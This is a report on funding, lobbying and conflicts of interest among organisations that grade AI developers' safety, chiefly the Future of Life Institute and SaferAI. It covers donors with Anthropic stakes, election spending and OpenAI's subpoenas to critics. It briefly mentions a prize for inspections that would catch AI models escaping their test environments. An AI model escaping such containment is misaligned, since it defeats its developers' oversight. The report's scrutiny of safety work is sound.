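FLI launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human on February 9, 2026. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that the campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Initial spending would range from $100,000 to several million dollars per state. FLI said it chose these states because several of them were considering AI laws. All five also had a US Senate race in November, and FLI presented the campaign as a way to bring ordinary Americans into "the 2026 election conversation."

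The advertisements are much less specific than FLI's lobbying. In one, Combs reported, a narrator asks whether children will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. Another praises the hands that built America and ends with "Protect what's human, regulate AI." Neither promotes a particular bill or focuses on human extinction, the risk that has concerned FLI for most of its history. FLI appears to think voters care more about their children and their jobs than about extinction.

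*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a separate document, sets out the policy details in 33 principles that FLI and its allies finalized at a meeting in New Orleans. One principle repeats the demand of October 2025 almost word for word. Others would require off-switches in powerful AI systems, forbid designs that let a system improve itself autonomously, and require outside review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that might be hard to control. The declaration also covers monopolies, addictive chatbots, the labeling of AI-generated content and legal personhood for AI. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, drew attention to criminal liability for executives whose AI causes certain serious harms, which could apply to the heads of companies that FLI grades.

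By late 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organizations had signed the declaration, including labor unions, evangelical groups and progressive campaigners. A coalition this broad can agree on principles more easily than on laws. The Project Liberty Institute signed but said some provisions on liability and competition still needed work. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation, declared support for the "spirit" of the principles and added its own demands about workers. The Future of Life Institute later brought more than 650 people to Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day event based on the declaration.

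FLI also commissioned a survey to show that the public agrees. In its *New Poll* (2026), 69% of 1,004 likely voters supported prohibiting superintelligence until the two conditions are met, and 9% opposed it. With a margin that wide, at least some of the support is likely real. The headline result, that voters prefer human control to speed by eight to one, is weaker evidence because respondents had to choose between two packages. One combined human control with protection for children, privacy rights and corporate accountability, while the other offered fast progress with few heavy rules. A voter who wanted only the child protection would probably have picked the first package and been counted as supporting all of it.

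### What FLI spends on persuasion

FLI spends far more on reaching the public than on registered lobbying. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, about 30% of what it spent on its own work that year. It hired the law firm Dentons for its federal lobbying, and its lobbying reports total about $450,000 for all years through March 2026, according to Congress.wiki, which compiles them. If FLI spends the full $8 million on Protect What's Human, that campaign alone will have cost almost eighteen times that total.

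The lobbying reports also cover less dramatic matters than the advertisements do. The older bills listed in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* are mostly annual budgets for science and commerce agencies, along with versions of the law that became the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and none would have paused or banned anything.

Lobbying disclosures are a poor guide to how much FLI lobbies. FLI reported to the Bundestag that it spent zero euros on lobbying in Germany in 2025 and had zero full-time-equivalent staff working on it. But the same entry lists three people who lobby for FLI there, including Tegmark, and mentions direct meetings with members of parliament. The zeros may only mean that these meetings were too rare to count.

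FLI's accounts use broader categories. In 2024 it spent $5.3 million of its $17.4 million on "Research, Outreach and Advocacy regarding Policy". The index probably falls under that heading too, because FLI describes it in the policy chapter of its annual report, between the California bill and the weapons treaty. The contact address for corrections to the index is also the policy team's general e-mail address, which suggests that FLI regards grading companies as part of its policy work. The address doesn't show who gathers the evidence or whether anyone in charge of advocacy can change it.

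In the same annual report, FLI's leaders wrote that progress in AI had confirmed their warnings about voluntary commitments by companies, and they cited the first index's poor results as part of the case for binding rules.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors became major election donors in 2026. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from developers, executives and investors to election groups with ties to the industry. Many of these groups are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. On the other side, AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on candidates who favor regulation, according to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026).

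Anthropic's money counts toward the first of these totals, so they don't show companies on one side and their critics on the other. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes Public First, which gave $3 million to a group backing a longtime supporter of AI safety laws in California, as Anthropic-backed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes much state regulation, but withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI staff protested. Anthropic and OpenAI's president have thus funded opposite sides, and the two companies have the highest grades in FLI's index.

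None of the four raters appears among the election donors in either article, and neither do Buterin, Tallinn, Tuna or Moskovitz. Curi mentions Coefficient Giving only as a longtime funder of AI safety groups. The articles name only some of the donors, and certain nonprofits can spend money on elections without revealing who gave it, so one of these people could still have contributed.

Legal restrictions make some of them unlikely to contribute directly. FLI is a 501(c)(3) charity, and US tax law forbids such charities to support or oppose candidates. Federal law also bars foreign organizations, such as SaferAI, from giving to American campaigns or super PACs. The same ban applies to foreign citizens, such as Tallinn, unless they are permanent residents of the United States.

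A charity may still advertise about issues during an election year and comment on the results. After the November vote, Kleinman (2026), FLI's head of US policy, said in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning" and that voters had rebuked candidates who took money from Silicon Valley. Kleinman named no races and gave no figures. Kleinman also accused AI companies of peddling "companions for children" and "replacement for workers", four months after FLI had published the companies' grades.

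### Where the index's advice matches FLI's campaigns

Each edition of the index also contains advice to the companies on how to improve their scores. Some of the July 2026 advice is close to what FLI asks of governments. The table pairs each main recommendation with the nearest position from FLI's campaigns.

| Advice in the Summer 2026 index | Developers | Nearest FLI campaign position |
|---|---|---|
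| Restore commitments to pause | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Six-month pause (2023); ban on superintelligence (2025) |
| Bring policy positions into line with safety commitments | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Binding laws such as SB 1047 and the EU AI Act |
| Set up audits of safety practices | Google DeepMind, Meta | Compulsory independent testing under the EU Code of Practice (2025) |
| Strengthen safeguards on military use | Anthropic | Treaty on autonomous weapons |
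| Make danger thresholds measurable | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | None in these campaigns |
| Create or strengthen protections for whistleblowers | Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | None in these campaigns |

FLI's lobbying and its advice to companies match most closely on outside checks. FLI asked the EU to make independent testing compulsory, and a year later it advised Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit. Auditing a company's procedures differs from testing its models, but both rest on the view that developers should not be the only judges of their own safety. That view is common well beyond FLI, and airlines and banks have had outside inspectors for decades.

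The advice on pausing resembles the Future of Life Institute's campaigns less than it first appears to. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised to stop if their own tests showed that a model was approaching a dangerous level of ability before adequate safeguards were ready. Both have since weakened those promises, and the institute wants them restored. Each promise applies to one company and takes effect only if that company finds a danger, whereas the institute's 2023 letter asked every lab to stop regardless. A person who opposes a ban on superintelligence could reasonably want companies to keep their voluntary promises. The Midas Project also asks companies to do this.

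The advice to OpenAI and Google DeepMind about their policy positions is the most political, because it concerns what the companies tell lawmakers. FLI complains that their leaders speak reassuringly about safety while the companies take a different position on legislation. OpenAI, for instance, opposed SB 1047, FLI's main American cause that year. FLI does not tell either company to support a particular bill, and it is reasonable to ask a company to be consistent. But the easiest way to follow the advice would be to stop opposing the kind of law that FLI supports.

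The index's advice omits much of FLI's public platform, including its calls for developers to stop working toward superintelligence, accept criminal liability for their executives, protect jobs and withdraw AI companions for children. The index has least in common with FLI's advertisements, even though FLI pays for both. It has more in common with FLI's lobbying in Brussels and Sacramento, which also concerned the safety plans, tests and audits of a few large developers.

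## Four views of whether these ties compromise the ratings

People who know about the raters' donors and campaigns still disagree about whether the grades are fair. Critics in the AI industry and the White House see safety groups as campaigners whose warnings serve a cause. Others worry about donors who own part of Anthropic, which both FLI and SaferAI rank first. FLI replies that its funding guarantees its independence. Readers can also set motives aside and judge the ratings only by their published evidence.

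### A campaigner cannot referee

The case against FLI starts from facts that FLI publishes. It wants governments to regulate AI developers and ban superintelligence. Poor grades help its campaign because they suggest that companies won't behave well unless forced to. FLI also controls the indicators, the evidence and the choice of reviewers. On this view, an organization with a stake in the grades shouldn't choose who assigns them, even if it is honest.

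FLI's officers connect the grades to the need for laws. When the Winter 2025 edition came out, Tegmark blamed the poor results on a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2025). In its summary of the latest edition, the Future of Life Institute (2026) writes that competition may reward profits over safety and that it wants to "counterbalance those incentives". Readers may suspect bias when a rater openly aims to counter the incentives of the companies it grades.

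The rated companies have made narrower complaints. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the latest ratings did not take into account "all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts", according to the news report *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns*. Mistral objected in 2026 that FLI's method penalizes open models. Both complaints were about what the ratings count, and neither complaint was that FLI marks companies down to get a law passed. Axios came closer to that accusation in its article on the 2026 grades, which pointed out that FLI "has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk".

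David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, made the broadest attack in November 2025. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that effective altruist billionaires had funded with $1 billion. Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and concludes that the movement is "a top down one". Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin also appear in FLI's finances. According to The Decoder, a super PAC similarly warned of a "vast force" that wants to slow AI down.

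Sacks argued that the "propaganda money" had worked, citing polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap could have many other causes. And if donors had manufactured the distrust, Americans should worry most about existential risk, the danger that worries the donors. But research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

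Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the same objection to Roytburg. He added that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and wants to realize AI's benefits.

Sacks was talking about public opinion, so his argument applies to scorecards only if wanting regulation makes a rater grade more harshly. FLI has reasons to avoid grading too harshly. It wants the grades to put pressure on companies, and a company that expects an F whatever it does has little reason to improve. FLI listed signs of progress for six of the nine developers in the 2026 edition. Tegmark was also pleased that more than half of the developers had answered that year's survey, telling Axios, "It shows that they care." Uniformly harsh grades could discourage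 this cooperation, but they would do less damage to FLI's campaign for a ban, which doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI did more than complain about its critics. In 2025 it used a lawsuit to demand information about who was funding them.

Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims accusing him of repeated attacks, including a "fake takeover bid". Parties to a lawsuit can subpoena outsiders for documents or testimony, and by mid-October OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

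Two of the seven were raters, FLI and The Midas Project. Another was Encode, a small policy group that had worked on SB 53. Its president, Sneha Revanur, is a reviewer for FLI's latest index. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* that Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project learned on August 19 that a man was at his door in Oklahoma with legal papers. OpenAI sent him two 15-page subpoenas, one for him and one for his organization. Tegmark received a subpoena that month, and FLI received one on October 2.

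Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #15* reproduces the nine requests that OpenAI made to Encode. OpenAI asked for the names of all Encode's funders, with the date and amount of every contribution, and for any communications about OpenAI with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or FLI. It also requested all documents about SB 53, OpenAI's governance, and Musk's bid for the company. OpenAI's subpoena to The Midas Project was similar and also covered all its funding sources, but did not mention SB 53.

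OpenAI said it sent the subpoenas because a competitor might be behind the criticism. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and other groups had campaigned against the restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that this raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination" (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). Kwon called the subpoenas routine and said lawyers normally negotiate to narrow such broad requests. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, accused the groups of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding, The Decoder reported.

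Johnston told Field that he didn't mind being asked about Musk. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so "if Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it". He objected to the other demands, which in practice would have given OpenAI a list of the journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had talked to. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that Musk had never funded Encode and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, called the subpoenas "quite broad".

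Some of the criticism came from people with ties to OpenAI. Michael Page, a former litigator and former OpenAI employee who later opposed the restructuring, pointed out that Encode's brief already contained funding information and that The Midas Project had not filed a brief. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said he was possibly risking his career when he wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

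OpenAI appears to have learned little. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on August 29 a federal magistrate judge ruled that further requests about Musk's bid and Meta's role in it would have to wait. Encode refused to provide its private communications, and Johnston avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted. In October Kwon wrote that the period for collecting evidence was over and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. The Decoder called the suspected connection to Musk unsubstantiated. The Midas Project still suffered, because every insurer Johnston approached for legal coverage turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

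OpenAI's suspicion of FLI had some basis in fact, since Musk provided seed money for FLI's first grant program. But FLI has since given Musk's xAI much lower grades than OpenAI, which would be odd if it were secretly campaigning for him. OpenAI was right that the public should know who funds the groups that judge it, but a rater can publish its donors without telling the company which former employees have talked to the rater.

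### Donors who own part of Anthropic

Other critics worry, conversely, that the raters may be too kind to Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a June 2026 essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, makes this argument in detail.

One view starts from the small number of donors. An organization that depends on a few large grants can lose nearly all its income if they end. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety methods but doesn't rate companies, reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. The tax filing doesn't explain the fall, and Redwood kept operating on its savings.

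The next premise is that the main donors have ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021, and a co-founder of Coefficient Giving now works there. The Philadelphia Inquirer also names Tallinn and Moskovitz as early investors. Tallinn's money supports SaferAI, which gives its highest score to Anthropic.

Funding might affect the ratings even if no donor asks for a particular result. The newsletter describes an argument from an online forum that funding will tend to go to groups whose work is compatible with the AI companies' continued operation, rather than to groups whose conclusions would constrain the industry. It also quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group that Coefficient Giving declined to fund, who described a field with "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". A rater in that position might soften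 a finding, or a harsher rater might never get started.

Inside the Black Box acknowledges that SaferAI's evaluations appear rigorous and have lowered Anthropic's score over time. It also found no evidence that the co-founder's job at Anthropic has affected Coefficient Giving's grants. It objects that "the arrangement is the problem, not the output". It argues that drug research would require disclosure if an early investor in a company funded the institute that evaluates the company's drug. This is close to Thompson's view that a conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone acts on it. The argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's score being too high, and it isn't evidence that the score is too high.

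Several of the essay's details are doubtful or wrong:

- **SaferAI's funding.** The newsletter calls Tallinn SaferAI's primary funder. He is only its largest known donor, and most of its budget probably comes from others.
- **Anthropic's scores.** It counts three downgrades but lists only three scores (2.2, 1.9 and 1.7 out of 5), which make two drops. The 1.7 matches SaferAI's 34% on a five-point scale, so a change in scoring method may explain some of the second drop.
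- **Coefficient Giving's grants.** It gives $336 million as the total for AI safety since 2017, and later as the total for all causes since 2011. Its AI safety grants for 2025 alone came to roughly $400 million.
- **The founders' pledge.** Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which the newsletter values at $37.8 billion and calls roughly seven times the $336 million. It is about 112 times as much.

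These mistakes weaken the essay's account of the wider field more than its point about SaferAI. An investor in Anthropic does help pay for a rating of Anthropic. The newsletter also reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and gives input on the ratings methodology. If that is correct, it may matter more than Tallinn's money, because someone who comments on the method can affect the scores more directly than a donor whose grants go through SFF's assessors.

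The argument applies less well to FLI because it has an endowment, so Tallinn's influence there would come from his vote on the board. The founders' pledge could widen the problem. It names no recipients, but any rater that accepted the money would depend on fortunes that rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many members of the AI safety movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt those companies. But he rejected the idea that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies.

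Some industry-backed super PACs accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting regulation that will favor Anthropic. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture means bending an industry's rules to a company's own advantage. Zeff reported that Sacks thought new laws would bury smaller startups in paperwork, and that Anthropic was the only major developer to endorse SB 53. Anthropic says that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny.

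### Philanthropy as the most independent money

Ratings cost money, and the other obvious sources of funding have large stakes in the result. OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion by September 2026, according to the Campaign Legal Center. If a better reputation for safety raised one company's value by 0.1%, it would gain about $1 billion, more than twenty times FLI's total spending in 2025. That would give the company a strong reason to influence any rater it paid.

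A government that buys some AI models and restricts others would not be a neutral sponsor of ratings. The Future of Life Institute refuses government money. It doesn't explain why on its finances page, but there are possible reasons in its latest index. Armed forces buy AI systems, and the index's reviewers criticized several developers for seeking military work. The US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its public release in June 2026. A rater funded by the White House in 2025 would have depended on an administration whose AI czar was attacking the safety movement.

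A philanthropist who wants to prevent a disaster has no product to sell and has a reason to want accurate grades, because praising a reckless company or condemning a careful one does nothing to make AI safer. The donor doesn't have to be neutral about AI for this reasoning to hold, as long as true information makes the donor's goal easier to reach than false information does. The reasoning is weaker for a donor who also owns shares in a developer.

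FLI makes part of this case itself, saying that Buterin's gift "helps guarantee the independence necessary to pursue our mission without compromise". It adds that no donor influences its positions except Tallinn, who votes under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors.

OpenAI's subpoenas show why secure funding matters. Encode has three employees and relied on lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had one employee and could not buy legal insurance. FLI can pay its lawyers from an endowment, so a developer would find FLI much harder to wear down. Fear of retaliation also seems common in the field, since many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted asked to remain anonymous to protect their groups.

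FLI promises independence for its mission, but that mission is what worries people who think a campaigning organization cannot rate AI developers impartially. Its statement about donors also covers its "positions", which it describes as policy positions. FLI does not say on its finances page who may influence the index.

Philanthropy can also affect how people receive a rating. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money going to opposing camps has polarized the field, so policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it. An official who has chosen a side may then dismiss an accurate grade because of who paid for it.

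### Checking the grade instead of the donor

The remaining view is that readers don't have to trust a rater's donors or motives, because they can inspect its work. None of the people quoted here makes exactly this argument for the ratings, though Adelstein's reply to Sacks relies on the same principle. Even *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which objects to SaferAI's funding, concedes that SaferAI's methodology is public and its criticisms are specific.

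One view is that false claims in a rating should come to light no matter who paid for it, because a grade is a judgment about what a developer has done and most of the evidence is public. If the rater publishes its criteria and evidence, anyone can look for mistakes. The developers are especially likely to, because they know their own practices and have a reason to defend themselves.

The raters have done much to make such checks possible. SaferAI publishes its reasoning for every score. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute devotes more than 90 pages to its grading sheets and the company survey.

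For example, FLI gives Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek identically worded advice in that index to publish a full safety framework, because none of them has one. Yet in the safety frameworks domain, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- and DeepSeek an F. There may be a good reason, such as other safety measures that FLI found at the first two companies, and a reader can search the grading sheets for one. But FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so the reader cannot find out whether most reviewers saw a difference or one reviewer was unusually harsh.

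Publication also exposes factual errors better than it settles disputes about criteria. A developer can prove that it has a whistleblower policy that a rater missed, but not that a scorecard should leave out support for FLI's Superintelligence Statement or give existential safety less weight. A reader who rejects a criterion can remove it and see whether the ranking changes if the rater publishes a separate score for it. SaferAI publishes such scores, but FLI's reviewers grade whole domains.

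Missing evidence is harder for outsiders to notice. If Google DeepMind is right that the ratings leave out some of its safety work, it is in the best position to say what is missing. Its interest in a better grade then gives it a reason to disclose more, which helps the public.

### Errors in opposite directions

The two alleged biases would produce different errors. If FLI's campaign distorts its index, the grades should be too low for every developer. If donors' shares in Anthropic distort a rating, Anthropic's grade should be too high, and the others may be accurate.

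Both could happen at once. Suppose that Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, deserve scores of 3.0 and 2.8. The rater's campaign lowers both scores by 0.4, and a donor's shares in Alder raise Alder's by 0.4. The published scores are then 3.0 and 2.4. Alder's score is correct because the two biases cancel, but its lead over Birch has tripled from 0.2 to 0.6. One would therefore look for a donor's influence by comparing the gap between developers with the gap that other graders find, and for a campaign's effect by comparing the overall level of the grades with the level given by graders who have no campaign.

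Critics who claim both that a rater's campaigning lowers its grades and that its donors' influence raises them should say in advance which bias they expect to be stronger. Otherwise they can explain any grade, and no result could prove them wrong.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* suggests that donors can steer a rater without giving it orders, but endowments and conflict-of-interest policies might prevent that. A rater's mission might change its grades, or only determine which subjects it studies. FLI's reviewers may also have employers and causes of their own, which could affect the results even if donors and staff never interfere. If philanthropy does distort the ratings, it is unclear whether any other way of paying for them would distort them less.

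## Do donors steer the raters?

A donor can influence a rater by voting on its board, threatening to stop paying, or funding only people who already agree with the donor. A rater may also guess what its donors want and supply it without anyone asking. Outsiders can check the records of votes and grants, but this guessing leaves almost no record.

### Buterin's break with FLI

Vitalik Buterin gave FLI about $500 million in 2021 but has since fallen out with it. On March 13, 2026, a month after FLI launched its advertising campaign, he posted on X to "make clear the record" about their relationship, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?*, whose headline includes the word "authoritarian."

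According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's AI Strategy* (2026), which summarizes his post, Buterin's main complaint was that FLI had moved from a broad plan for reducing existential risks to cultural and political action. He also warned that biosafety restrictions, once tied to political enforcement, could eventually lead to a ban on open-source AI. A law could have this effect if it required developers to make sure their models can't help anyone build a pathogen. A company that runs its model on its own servers could block such requests, but a company that publishes its model for download couldn't stop users from removing the safeguards. Strict enforcement would then make it illegal to publish a capable model.

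Buterin would rather fund defenses. His approach, which he calls d/acc, favors open-source protective technology, such as secure hardware and early pandemic detection, over regulatory control.

FLI carried on regardless, and its head of US policy was still celebrating the "pro-human movement" after the November elections. The index didn't move toward Buterin's views either. If he had any influence over the grades, it would be odd for Mistral, which releases its models openly, to finish last.

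Buterin has no hold over the organization because he gave all the money at once, in 2021, and attached no conditions. In the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, he can no longer respond to disappointment with "exit" (taking his money elsewhere), only with "voice" (complaining).

Buterin's gift makes FLI independent of him, but it also reduces the financial pressure on FLI to correct its mistakes. If the index began to favor one developer for bad reasons, an annual donor could ask for an explanation before giving again. A company that sells ratings can lose customers, but FLI gives its index away. Its reviewers could resign and the press could criticize it, but neither would affect its budget. The Lightcone Foundation could stop funding FLI, but it exists to support FLI's sister organization and is unlikely to be a severe critic.

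### Tallinn's vote and his Anthropic shares

Jaan Tallinn has a vote at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as one of its five directors. He can decide a question alone only when the other four split evenly. FLI says on its finances page that its staff develop policy positions and the board makes sure those positions fit the mission. His vote therefore gives him some influence over what FLI campaigns for, but no documented influence over the grades.

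The worry about Tallinn comes from his investments. He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. Semafor traces his concern about AI to a four-hour conversation in 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Through MIRI, Tallinn met Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Tallinn and Amodei therefore belonged to the same circle for years before Anthropic existed. By 2023 Tallinn thought he had failed, even though he had backed two of the most successful companies in the field.

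In early 2021 Amodei approached Tallinn as a potential investor, as Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports. Tallinn led the first funding round that year. He also joined the second, a $580 million round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, according to the EA Forum.

According to the Forbes.kz headline from November 29, 2026, Anthropic made Tallinn a billionaire. The article's opening does not give the size of his stake, but even a small one could be worth that much. Sound Ventures, an early investor, reportedly owns 0.5% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $8.75 billion at the end of the first day of trading, according to InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026). At that price, a 0.06% stake would be worth about $1 billion.

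The stock listing made this conflict of interest larger and easier to see. Fortune (2026) reported that investors were discussing a $350 billion valuation for Anthropic in January 2026. The Sound Ventures figures imply a valuation of about $1.75 trillion in November, five times as much. The last recorded SFF grants to raters date from 2025, before most of that rise, so Tallinn had much less at stake when he made them.

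Anthropic's shares now also trade publicly, so their price changes daily. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company sold them at $83. They closed their first day at $97.17, so an investor who held $1 billion of stock at the offering price gained about $171 million that day. By comparison, Tallinn's grants for all of 2024 came to $51 million, by his own account in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*.

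Tallinn gives away so much that it's hard to believe he would skew a rating to get richer, but he still has a conflict of interest. A donor who plans to give a fortune away has more to give when Anthropic's shares rise, and could sincerely believe that a higher price is good for the world.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* says that Tallinn also sits on Anthropic's board as an observer, who attends meetings but can't vote. Without confirmation from Tallinn or Anthropic, the claim remains unproven. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* (2023), a biography published that December by the Singapore Conference on AI, lists several boards and his former position at DeepMind but nothing at Anthropic. A short biography might omit an observer's seat, and he could have taken one later. The role would matter because an observer regularly hears the company's side from its managers, while an ordinary shareholder may never speak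 to them.

### Can a donor punish a bad grade?

A donor who dislikes a rating can decline to renew a grant. AI Lab Watch was the most exposed to this, since SFF was its only known funder. SaferAI has other donors, and FLI no longer needs Tallinn's money.

SaferAI gave Anthropic poor marks in its first ratings, published in 2024. Tallinn does not appear to have punished it for this, since SFF recommended $200,000 and a matching pledge for SaferAI in its 2025 round, up from $95,000 the year before.

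None of the four raters is among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) main-round grants for 2026. SFF gives no reason, but there are possible explanations other than donor pressure. AI Lab Watch had stopped updating its scorecard, FLI has an endowment, and either SaferAI or The Midas Project may not have applied. Several groups that don't rate anyone, including Encode, the AI Policy Institute and MIRI, also disappeared from the list. SFF also planned three themed rounds for 2026, so some of these groups may have sought money there.

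Retaliating through SFF would also be awkward, because its assessors may support projects outside the funders' stated priorities. But Tallinn makes the final decision on the amounts, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether he or the assessors had made a cut.

In 2025 Tallinn described SFF's money as "ridiculously contested" and announced an experiment to encourage applicants to raise funds more widely. A donor who wanted obedient grantees would have little reason to help them find other donors. Still, the competition makes each grant harder to replace and gives applicants a reason to avoid annoying anyone who might assess them.

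### Choosing people who already agree

Donors can look from the start for raters who share their views, so they don't need to threaten anyone. This search can be entirely honest.

The assessors at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) are the obvious place to look for donor influence. Two of the four named main-track assessors in 2025 were Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, one of the most pessimistic groups in the field. The freedom track recommended nearly all of SaferAI's money that year. SFF names two of its assessors, Nell Watson and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, while a third stayed anonymous. SFF's grant list also shows that Tallinn gave Mowshowitz $200,000 in 2024. The gift ties Tallinn to an assessor, but because it was unconditional, it gives him no more leverage over Mowshowitz than Buterin has over FLI.

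The main track gave SaferAI nothing, although MIRI's leaders might have been expected to back it if the assessors were choosing raters for being pessimistic about AI. The track did support AI Lab Watch, a scorecard built around existential risk.

The rest of Tallinn's giving shows more clearly what kind of agreement SFF selects for. The table lists, in thousands of dollars, his recorded grants to several groups that campaign on AI policy and to the three raters without an endowment. Matching pledges are listed separately.

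| Recipient | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 main round |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global and PauseAI Deutschland | none | none | 1,055 |
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | 5,067 | 1,061 | 135, plus up to 357 |
| AI Policy Institute | 442 | 1,635 | none |
| Encode | 50 | 516 | none |
| SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and The Midas Project | 126 | 571, plus up to 111 | none |

PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Its global organization received $1,017,000 from Tallinn in the 2026 round and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn's contribution alone almost exactly equals the total SFF has ever recommended for SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and The Midas Project, counting all of SaferAI's matching pledge.

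Both men invested in Anthropic, and a halt would stop Anthropic from building the products that justify its share price. Donors who wanted to protect their shares would not fund a campaign for a halt. The record contains no evidence that the two men support PauseAI because they think it will fail and make milder rules look reasonable, and that would be a complicated way to protect an investment.

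Tallinn is also funding closer scrutiny of the developers. SFF's sister company is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI companies would check one another for leaks and for models that escape their test environments. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million of the prize.

His giving therefore favors people who consider AI dangerous and want more control over the companies that build it. A rater that thinks the danger is mostly hype would probably find it harder to get a grant. This bias could affect which criteria raters include, such as giving existential safety its own domain, and it could make the ratings strict toward every developer. It is no particular reason to expect a high score for Anthropic.

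### Moskovitz and Karnofsky

Moskovitz, like Tallinn, invested in Anthropic, but his link to the raters is much weaker. He took part in the 2021 funding round that Tallinn led, though the EA Forum does not list the amount he invested. FLI is the only rater known to have received his money, and it did so more than a year before publishing its first index.

Holden Karnofsky's case concerns a grantmaker more than a donor. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The newsletter objects that no mechanism prevents his job from influencing Coefficient Giving's grants, even without evidence that it has.

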